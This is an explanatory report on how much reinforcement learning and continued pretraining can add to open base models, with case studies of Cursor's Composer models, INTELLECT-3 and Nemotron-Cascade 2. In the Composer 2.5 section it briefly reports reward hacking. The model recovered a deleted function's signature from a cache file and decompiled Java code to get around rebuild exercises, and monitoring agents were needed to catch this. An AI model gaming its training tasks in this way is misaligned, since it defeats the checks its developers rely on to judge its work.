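Nvidia researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of maths, code, science and logic puzzles. When both models were given many attempts at each problem, the trained model beat its starting point on a range of tasks, including some that the starting model never solved. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak, and on some maths tests the set of solvable problems did not grow. ProRL trained for longer and on more varied tasks than Yue and colleagues did, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

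A later project got larger gains in maths by adding a little teaching. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out to fix GRPO's inability to learn from problems on which every attempt fails. Their method repeats three steps:

1. They sample up to 256 answers to each training problem to find out which ones the model can solve, and how rarely.
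2. They pick 10 problems that the model solves only rarely and 10 that lie just out of reach, get worked solutions from a teacher model, and fine-tune on those.
3. They run ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to be hard but mostly still solvable.

Three rounds of this on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

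The new solutions came at least partly from the teacher, so this doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. But Cai and colleagues needed only 20 problems per round, compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1. A developer that can obtain a few good solutions, from a stronger model or perhaps from its own experts, may need little data to extend what its base model can solve.

### Coverage

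The theory of the ceiling is about how much probability a base model gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this by comparing the model with the distribution of its pretraining data. If a good answer has a probability of 10 per cent in the data and 0.1 per cent in the model, the model makes it 100 times too rare. For any number N, they define

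Cov_N = the share of answers, drawn from the data distribution, that the model makes at least N times too rare

The paper proves that if a developer samples about N answers and keeps the best, the shortfall in success is roughly Cov_N, so a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for repeated sampling to work. For reinforcement learning, it says only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

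Pretraining loss is an average, so it can hide bad coverage. Suppose model A makes every good answer 10 times too rare, while model B gives 90 per cent of them exactly the right probability and makes the other 10 per cent ten billion times too rare. Both have the same loss, because loss depends on the average logarithm of these ratios. With 5 attempts B is clearly better, but with 100 attempts A covers everything and B still misses a tenth. A developer planning a lot of reinforcement learning might therefore prefer A, even though B would look far better on a normal benchmark.

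More encouragingly, the main theorem shows that next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect, and can do so faster than it improves the loss. The total loss on an answer tends to grow with the answer's length, but the bound on coverage doesn't, which helps explain how a base model can occasionally produce long correct solutions. The result assumes that the pretraining data contain good answers to the task. It also doesn't guarantee steady progress. In a small experiment on graph problems, coverage sometimes got worse even as the model kept getting closer to the data on average.

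### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out what it costs to go beyond that coverage. The argument, leaving out smaller factors, goes like this:

1. An answer has L tokens, with V options for each, so there are V^L possible answers. Exactly one is correct.
2. If the base gives the correct answer probability α, the algorithm needs about 1/α attempts to find it. After that, it can make the answer reliable fairly efficiently.
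3. If the base does no better than guessing on a prompt, α is about 1/V^L, and finding the answer takes about V^L attempts.
4. If the base is this bad on 5 per cent of prompts, reinforcement learning can quickly bring the error down to about 5 per cent. In the worst case, going much lower takes a number of reward queries that grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

In one simulation, each answer is 128 tokens long and each token is one of 32 options, which gives about 10^193 possible answers, too many to search with any amount of compute. But if a checker scores the answer after every token, the algorithm has to try at most 32 options at each of the 128 positions, or about 4,100 in all. Four of the 32 groups of prompts started with a probability of success below one in a trillion. Rewarding each step improved these groups, but rewarding only the final answer never did.

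Real training doesn't meet several of the theory's assumptions. The theory covers a linear model whose internal features stay fixed, while reinforcement learning on a language model usually changes the whole network. It also assumes only one sequence of tokens is correct, while a maths checker accepts any text that ends in the right number, and there may be a huge number of such texts. Finally, a worst-case bound has to hold even when training on solvable prompts teaches the model nothing about the unsolved ones, though in practice some of that learning often carries over.

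In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's one check on real models, neither Alibaba's Qwen3-8B nor its base solved any of the hardest MATH-500 problems in 64 attempts at each. This fits the barrier but is weak evidence for it, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem would usually fail all 64 times. The theorem is more useful for explaining why training with all-or-nothing rewards stalls on very hard problems than for predicting where a given base will stop improving.

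Partial credit can help real language models too. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem that it solved in 3.9 per cent of attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised the success rate to 10.2 per cent. The rate reached 92.2 per cent when another model also gave credit for five intermediate steps.

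Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour almost absent from the base. But a model with a 3.9 per cent chance per attempt would already solve the problem within 64 attempts about 92 per cent of the time, so the base model's ability was not the limit. When they first trained the model away from the correct answer, success stayed at zero even with partial credit, although the model learned some of the steps. The experiment shows that partial credit greatly speeds up learning. It also required someone to know the solution steps in advance, which is much harder to arrange for thousands of problems than for one.

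### What pretraining has to supply

Outsiders rarely know exactly what data a commercial base model was pretrained on, so they can't tell whether post-training added a skill or the base already had it. Several groups have avoided this problem by pretraining small models themselves or by inventing tasks.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, each needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various difficulties. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

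On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, and Zhang and colleagues think it has the same cause, since pretraining data already cover ordinary maths and code heavily. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base could solve only occasionally, did raise pass@128. It also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base could almost never solve. A worst-case theorem does not capture this kind of carry-over. The gains in pass@128 reached 42 per cent when the difficulty was well matched, and disappeared when the problems were too easy or much too hard.

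A second experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up 0 or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to it. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the base had seen only two-operation problems in that setting. One per cent of this pretraining run is about 100 million tokens. If anything similar holds for large models, a firm in a specialised field could prepare a base for reinforcement learning with a modest amount of continued pretraining. Zhang and colleagues also found that moving part of a fixed compute budget from reinforcement learning to midtraining improved results on the hardest tasks by 10.8 per cent.

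Knowing the parts of a solution isn't always enough. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The test required two to four operations in a row, including both kinds. Some models also saw 100 or 300 examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning.

| Model and earlier training | pass@1 before and after | pass@64 before and after |
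|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, single operations only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B, single operations only | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |

All of these models could do each operation almost perfectly on its own. Qwen still learned nothing from reinforcement learning until it had seen some combinations, because it never produced a complete solution for the algorithm to reward. Gemma, Google's model, also appeared to start from zero, but Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work. So a score of zero on a test doesn't prove that reinforcement learning will fail, especially if the training set includes slightly easier problems.

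These results also make the original dispute look less like a contradiction. If a base already solves most problems within 64 attempts, its pass@64 has little room to grow. A base that solves a few can improve a lot on both measures, as the model with 100 combined examples did. A base that solves none usually needs some other kind of training first. However, these are toy tasks, and real problems rarely split into two known operations.

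In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a somewhat richer test using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. The better a model predicted human moves after pretraining, the higher its pass@1 after a given amount of reinforcement learning (rank correlation 0.93 to 0.99). In the larger models, pass@16 barely changed during reinforcement learning, and more pretraining was often a better way to raise it.

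Shen and colleagues also tracked the probability of individual moves. On easy puzzles, training mostly made correct moves the model already favoured more likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves the model preferred. The two effects partly cancel out, which helps explain how a model can discover some solutions while its overall pass@16 stays flat.

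### Bases trained for too long

A better-pretrained base isn't always a better starting point. Training far past 20 tokens per parameter saves on running costs but may make a model harder to improve later. *The Coverage Principle* cites several studies in which a better next-token predictor did not lead to a better final model. One of them, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Jacob Springer and colleagues, compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues think that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so the same amount of fine-tuning damages more of what the model learned in pretraining.

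*Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025), by Seng Pei Liew and Takuya Kato, finds a related limit for continued pretraining. The more tokens a base has already been trained on, the more slowly its loss falls as the number of new tokens grows, and this slowdown follows a predictable curve. A heavily trained base still gives a developer a large head start, but that head start shrinks over very long continued pretraining, and a model trained from scratch could eventually catch up.

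Neither result bears much directly on reinforcement learning, where the evidence is more reassuring. Shen and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and saved checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and reached higher scores after it. But even the last checkpoint was trained on only 200 tokens per parameter, far fewer than the 2,300 or more in Springer and colleagues' comparison.

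Qwen2.5-7B is in that range. It was trained on 18 trillion tokens, about 2,600 per parameter, and reinforcement learning still more than doubled its pass@1 in Yue and colleagues' experiment. A less heavily trained Qwen might have gained even more, but overtraining didn't prevent a large improvement. Overtraining is harder to define for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek's V4-Flash was trained on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter but far fewer per total parameter, and these studies don't show which ratio matters.

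A developer worried about overtraining could start from an earlier checkpoint, if one is available. The Allen Institute publishes them for Olmo 3, but few of the strongest open models come with any. Without one, the main precaution is to fine-tune gently and keep testing the abilities the model had at the start.

### What a developer can add to a fixed base

A developer can estimate the ceiling before committing to a base. It needs a few hundred problems from its own field, a reliable checker and many attempts at each problem. Suppose it samples 64 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of 300 problems from a model with 13 billion active parameters. That takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 28 chip-hours at 5 per cent utilisation, which costs less than $60 at $2 an hour. The result also shows where to spend the training budget:

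- If the base solves a problem in some attempts but not most, ordinary reinforcement learning should make it more reliable. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing training problems this way and repeating the selection as the model improves.
- If the base can do each step but never finishes, it probably needs worked examples, easier versions of the task or credit for intermediate steps before reinforcement learning can help.
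- If the base lacks the knowledge or has barely seen the field, continued pretraining is the more promising route. Cursor did a lot of it for Composer 2 before reinforcement learning, which then raised the best-of-k score as well as the average.

Factual knowledge is probably the hardest thing to add in post-training. Post-training barely narrowed the large lead of DeepSeek's V4-Pro over V4-Flash on short factual questions, although the two scored almost the same afterward on fixing software bugs. A developer can therefore use post-training to make up for much more of a base model's weakness if it wants a good coding agent than if it wants a model with broad knowledge.

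The ceiling matters most on problems that an open base never solves but a leading laboratory's newer base sometimes does. The laboratory can simply run more reinforcement learning on these problems, but a developer using the open base needs solutions from a stronger model or experts, a substantial pretraining run of its own, or a better open base from someone else.

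## Cursor's Composer models: an open base with more compute added than it cost

Cursor is an American company whose coding tool, also called Cursor, lets AI agents read, edit and run software. It is the best-documented case of a developer doing a very large amount of its own training on an open base. It built Composer 2 (March 2026) and Composer 2.5 (May 2026) on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both models nearly matched the best coding models of the time and cost much less to use. But Cursor's own training took several times as much compute as Moonshot's pretraining, so the case is better evidence about what a developer with plenty of chips can do with an open base than about whether an open base can make up for a shortage of chips.

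### How the base became public

When Cursor released the first Composer in October 2025, it would not say what the model was built on. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush, when asked directly about the base, said the company's main focus was reinforcement learning. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning more than 20-fold for Composer 1.5 and added continued pretraining for Composer 2.

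Cursor didn't mention an outside base when it launched Composer 2 either. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer intercepted the tool's network traffic within hours and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, then confirmed the connection. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), co-founder Aman Sanger calls the omission "a miss". Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

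VentureBeat suggests that Cursor kept quiet because its valuation of $29.3 billion depended on being seen as an AI research company, and because some customers worry about Chinese technology. Other companies have the same reasons to stay silent, and Cursor's base became known only because of a technical slip. So public announcements probably undercount the commercial models built on open bases.

### Choosing Kimi

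Cursor considered three open models, all Chinese, and tested each in three ways:

| Candidate | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Error in tracking edits (lower is better) | Error in predicting Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

The knowledge test consists of questions that earlier Composer models could answer only by searching the web or reading a library's source code. In the tracking test, the model must reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The last column gives the model's total prediction error on Cursor's private codebase, which Moonshot and its rivals could not have trained on.

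DeepSeek's model won two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi for its general strength and for practical reasons such as how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored scores on agentic coding tests because reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically. Other developers choosing a base could learn from this, since public leaderboards mostly rank finished models on the kind of test Cursor ignored.

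### Continued pretraining

Cursor first continued Kimi's training on a large mix of data, most of it code. It used most of the compute on 32,000-token sequences, then trained more briefly on 256,000-token ones so the model could handle large codebases. It then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

During this training, the loss on Cursor's own codebase fell log-linearly, which normally means that each doubling of the training tokens lowers the loss by about the same amount. If so, a developer that had enough compute for only a tenth as many tokens would miss the improvement from a little over three doublings but keep the rest.

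To check that a lower loss leads to a better agent, Cursor tried the recipe on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. It made three versions with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their chess experiments.

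Three versions of one small model are limited evidence. The versions with more pretraining also had more total compute, so the test can't show whether Cursor would have done better by using the extra compute for reinforcement learning. The result is also slightly at odds with the choice of Kimi, whose error on Cursor's code was 18 per cent higher than DeepSeek's, though a relationship between versions of one model may not hold between models from different laboratories.

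### Reinforcement learning on realistic work

Cursor ran the reinforcement learning in simulated sessions of its own product, with the same tools that customers' agents use. The model made a group of attempts at each task, as in GRPO, but Cursor did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because doing so can magnify small differences between them. For example, if all eight attempts at a task succeed and four of them earn an extra 0.01 for tidier code, the rewards are 1.00 and 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Dividing by it gives advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if half the attempts had failed. Without the division, they are −0.005 and +0.005.

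Cursor never trained on the same task twice, which avoided the heavy repetition in Yue and colleagues' experiment. Later in the run, Cursor picked more tasks that took the model many steps or a lot of reasoning.

Some tasks produce more text than the model can take in at once. Composer 2 learned to stop, summarise its work and continue from the summary. The final reward applied to the summaries as well as the work, so training encouraged summaries that led to success.

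Cursor also penalised wasted effort, using this formula:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With invented values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, the next 5 add another 2, and the next 7 another 2. The penalty helps keep Composer cheap to run by pushing it to finish easy tasks quickly, but does little to discourage it from persisting with hard ones.

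During training, the average score and the best-of-k score (the best result from several attempts at the same task) both rose. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this to suggest that the model learned new ways of solving problems rather than just repeating those it already knew.

That may be right, but it depends on the number of attempts. If training raises the chance of solving a task from 5 to 30 per cent, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 34 to 94 per cent, even though the model could sometimes solve the task before training. Yue and colleagues' base models overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts. Cursor's result shows that average scores can rise a lot without a loss of variety at the number of attempts it tested. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning raised the limit set by the base model.

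### Scores for Composer 2

Cursor compared Composer 2 with its base model and with leading models on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and on two public ones. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether models can fix real bugs in several programming languages. Each model's developer reported the scores in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
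| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer's improvement over Kimi depends heavily on the test. It scores 25 points higher on CursorBench and 11 to 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scores almost 9 points higher than Kimi does in Cursor's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, but less than 1 point higher than the score Moonshot reports for Kimi. Unlike Kimi, Composer was trained in that harness, so part of the apparent gain comes from familiarity with the tools.

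Cursor made CursorBench from its own engineers' coding sessions. The tasks look more like real work than those in public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. The tasks come from private code, so other developers are unlikely to have trained on them. But Cursor trained Composer on tasks chosen to resemble what its users do, with the same tools they use. This helps Cursor's customers but makes CursorBench a poor measure of coding ability outside Cursor.

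How Composer 2 compares with the leading models also depends on which scores are used. On Terminal-Bench, it beats Opus 4.6 by nearly 4 points using Opus's score from the official leaderboard, but trails by nearly 4 using the score Anthropic reports. GPT-5.4 leads on all three tests, though its Terminal-Bench score of 66.5 treats five tasks refused by OpenAI's safety filters as failures.

### Composer 2.5

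Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. For some tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working program and Composer had to rebuild it. The program's existing tests checked the result. The model sometimes found ways around the exercise. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface it was supposed to work out. Cursor needed monitoring agents to catch these workarounds.

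Cursor also found a way to correct single mistakes in very long attempts, where it is hard to tell from the final reward which step went wrong. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and recorded the model's new probabilities. It then trained the model to produce those probabilities without the reminder. Because the model acted as its own teacher, Cursor didn't need a stronger model for this method.

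Cursor reports these scores, on a harder version of CursorBench than the one it used for Composer 2:

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.1, highest setting listed | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| CursorBench 3.1, default setting | 52.2 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |

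Independent tests show similar results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the Coding Agent Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, behind Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65. Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, about a ninth of the $4.14 for Opus at its highest setting. Composer performs nearly as well as these models, with the main exception of command-line work, where GPT-5.5 leads by 13 points.

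### How much compute Cursor added

eWeek and VentureBeat both report Robinson's statement that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from its base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor itself states on its product page that 85 per cent went into its own additional training. Neither figure is an absolute amount, but the base's compute gives one:

total compute = compute of the base / the base's share of the total

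The base took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP if only K2's pretraining counts, or 5.9 × 10²⁴ with the further training that produced K2.5, so the totals also roughly double:

| Derived compute, in FLOP | Counting K2 only | Counting K2 and K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, total | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2, added by Cursor | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5, total | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
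| Composer 2.5, added by Cursor | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

The higher figures are more likely for Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Composer* page has a chart with separate shares for Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's own training, and BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* gives the two Kimi shares as 7.5 per cent each. Moonshot used nearly as many tokens in the second stage as in the first, so their shares should be nearly equal. The match suggests that Cursor counted FLOP and not chip-hours. If Cursor's own share is in chip-hours, the table overstates the compute it added, because reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Robinson's figure of a quarter is rounder, and it isn't clear whether it covers both stages.

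Under the assumptions used earlier for pretraining (25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour), 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $75 million, compared with $13 million for the base. Cursor's actual cost could be higher, because utilisation is low in reinforcement learning, or lower, because it used newer chips and did much of the arithmetic at low precision.

On these figures, Cursor added more than three times the compute that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro, so it had enough to pretrain a competitive base itself. Starting from Kimi probably saved it time and expertise as much as chips. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano and Dzhulgakov describe starting with an open base as a way to get a useful model to users quickly and then specialise it around how they use it.

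### Training from scratch with SpaceX

In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI laboratory xAI. Cursor wrote that it had wanted to take its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute", and that it would now use xAI's Colossus data centres. The deal gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, which SpaceX later exercised.

When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the new model would take 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, one of Cursor's founders later put the increase at ten to twenty times and said the model would be about as large as Opus and GPT. A summary of Robinson's talk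 at the AI Engineer conference (2026) links the plan to behavioural weaknesses that remained in Composer 2.5.

Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI and Cursor released on 8 July 2026, is probably the larger model Cursor promised in May. *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the first model Cursor has built for more than software engineering, which fits the plan, and says Cursor trained it jointly with SpaceXAI. But Cursor doesn't explicitly say it is the promised model. In early December, Cursor's Composer page still said the larger model was in training, though the page may have been out of date.

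"From scratch" may also overstate how much Cursor's role changed. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes a newly pretrained mixture-of-experts model that was then trained further on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data. If SpaceXAI did most of the pretraining, Cursor again specialised another team's base model, this time from a team within the same group.

The larger model did not overtake the leading models. Musk called it "Opus-class", and SpaceXAI published scores above those of Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, but Axios' *Scoop* reports that the company did not claim to beat the largest and newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cursor left CursorBench out of the comparison because an old copy of its codebase had accidentally ended up in the training data.

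Cursor kept Composer as its cheaper model and promised in July to release a new version soon. Composer 2.5 was still the current version in early December, when SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by July, so a specialised model that was near the frontier in May soon needed a successor.

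### What the case implies for developers with fewer chips

Composer is better evidence for the view that a developer can reach parity in a chosen domain than for the other two views. Cursor had never released a model pretrained from scratch, yet Composer came within a few points of the leaders on most coding tests at a much lower price. Cursor's published comparisons cover only software work, so they don't show how Composer would do in other fields.

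The case also offers some support for the view that compute still determines how capable a model is. Scores rose each time Cursor increased its training, and once the company had access to far more chips, it chose to build a larger model without an open base. But other things changed along with compute. Composer 2 added continued pretraining, and Composer 2.5 had harder tasks and better feedback. SpaceX also has commercial reasons to want its own model that does not depend on a Chinese competitor.

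Composer is much weaker evidence that reuse removes most of the barrier, because that holds only if further training takes few chips and little money. On the estimate above, Cursor's training would have cost well over a hundred times as much as Thomson's final run. Cursor also trained on Nvidia B300s, then among the most powerful chips available, and wrote low-precision software specifically for that generation. A developer with older chips would need different software and more chip-hours.

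Cursor also benefits from its users' interactions, which it uses as reward signals. It can release an improved checkpoint several times a day. A new company could download Kimi K2.5 but would not have a record of how large numbers of professional programmers work with agents.

A smaller developer could still copy much of the method, including the tests for choosing a base and the trial on a small Qwen model before the full-scale run. It is unclear how much of the 25-point gain on CursorBench it would get with a tenth of the compute. Between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own training compute rose about 1.9-fold, if both percentages count the base in the same way, and the score on the harder version of CursorBench rose from 52.2 to 63.2. Better methods explain some of that increase, but there was little sign that the returns to further training were running out, even after Cursor had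 used several times the compute that went into the base.

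## What other developers have built, including those short of chips

A few hundred chips are enough to noticeably improve an open base model, and small teams have published methods for doing so. But no developer known to be under chip export controls has reached near-frontier capability by further training someone else's model. The Chinese laboratories closest to the frontier pretrain their own base models, and the start-up behind South Korea's highest-scoring national model of mid-2026 also pretrained its own.

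### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. The company built the model on the base checkpoint of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on maths, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software tasks. The work took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips, including ablations (trial runs that change one part of the method at a time).

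Running 512 chips for 60 days takes about 737,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 an hour. An H200 has the same peak speed as the H800 used in earlier estimates, so at 5 to 20 per cent utilisation the compute comes to:

737,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 1.3 to 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Z.ai's pretraining took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Prime Intellect added 8 to 31 per cent of that amount. Cursor added several times as much compute as its base model had taken.

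The true figure could be even lower. The first round of fine-tuning covered about 217 billion tokens, which takes only 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. In each step of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 4,096 answers and learned from them. A step took 480 of the chips about 25 minutes, which is 200 chip-hours, or $400. If the answers averaged 20,000 tokens, which is a guess, the arithmetic on the model's parameters used only about 1 per cent of the chips' peak speed. The cost estimate, however, may be too low, because Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* announcement mentions six months of work on ablations, some of it presumably before the two-month run.

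Prime Intellect is short of compute because it lacks money, not because export controls stop it from buying chips. Its 512 chips have about a four-hundredth of the speed of the 200,000-chip cluster assumed earlier for a leading laboratory. Z.ai, which paid for the pretraining, does work under export controls. The subsidy therefore went from a chip-restricted Chinese developer to an unrestricted American one, as it did when Cursor built on Moonshot's model.

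### What better post-training adds to the same base

Z.ai had already post-trained GLM-4.5-Air, so its version and INTELLECT-3 let us compare two teams' post-training of the same base. Nvidia's models allow a similar comparison. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same base as Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active, but uses a different post-training method.

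| Test | GLM-4.5-Air → INTELLECT-3 | Nemotron-3-Nano → Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 82.0 → 88.0 | 89.1 → 92.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 61.5 → 69.3 | 68.3 → 87.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 73.3 → 74.4 | 73.0 → 76.1 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 13.3 → 14.6 | 10.6 → 17.7 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.9 → 81.9 | 78.3 → 79.8 |

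The Nvidia model's largest gain was in programming, which was also nearly the largest gain for INTELLECT-3. Neither model's GPQA score changed much. GPQA questions often depend on specialised facts, which are hard to add in post-training, as DeepSeek's V4 models showed.

The pattern has exceptions. INTELLECT-3's largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, which is mainly a knowledge test. Senghaas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B beat GLM-4.5-Air by 4 points on GPQA but scored almost 7 points lower on MMLU-Pro, so something other than knowledge, perhaps the format of the answers, may have affected the MMLU-Pro scores. Nvidia's 7-point rise on Humanity's Last Exam is easier to explain, since that test contains a lot of maths.

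INTELLECT-3 drew on a second subsidy, the output of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 671-billion-parameter model. Most of its fine-tuning examples came from public datasets of reasoning generated by R1-0528, and Prime Intellect used the same model to generate examples of agents at work. INTELLECT-3 ended up well ahead of R1-0528 in maths (88.0 against 73.4 on AIME 2025) and coding (69.3 against 62.5 on LiveCodeBench), probably through reinforcement learning, but stayed 3 points behind on GPQA, which tests specialised science.

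Senghaas and colleagues say INTELLECT-3 matches GLM-4.6, Z.ai's next model, which is much larger, on AIME. But GLM-4.6 was ahead by one or two points on AIME and by about four on LiveCodeBench and GPQA. The comparison includes no closed models and no scores for software or web-research tasks, although the team trained on both. If open models trail closed ones by about six months, as Lambert estimates, INTELLECT-3 was probably at least that far behind closed models overall. Its scores were still rising when training stopped, so more compute would probably have helped.

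Yang and colleagues used a more elaborate method. They ran reinforcement learning on one domain or group of domains at a time, which let them choose settings to suit each. Later stages can damage abilities gained in earlier ones, so they kept the checkpoint that did best in each domain and used it as a teacher to restore what was lost. The fine-tuning data again came largely from stronger open models, including 1.8 million maths solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 generated using a Python tool.

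The finished model reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and two programming olympiads, despite having only 3 billion active parameters. It was much weaker as an agent. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, it scored 21.1, compared with 40.5 for a Qwen3.5 model of similar size and 58.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also trailed the Qwen model by 8 points on GPQA. Yang and colleagues conclude that they need stronger pretraining to improve the model's knowledge and more reinforcement learning to improve its work as an agent.

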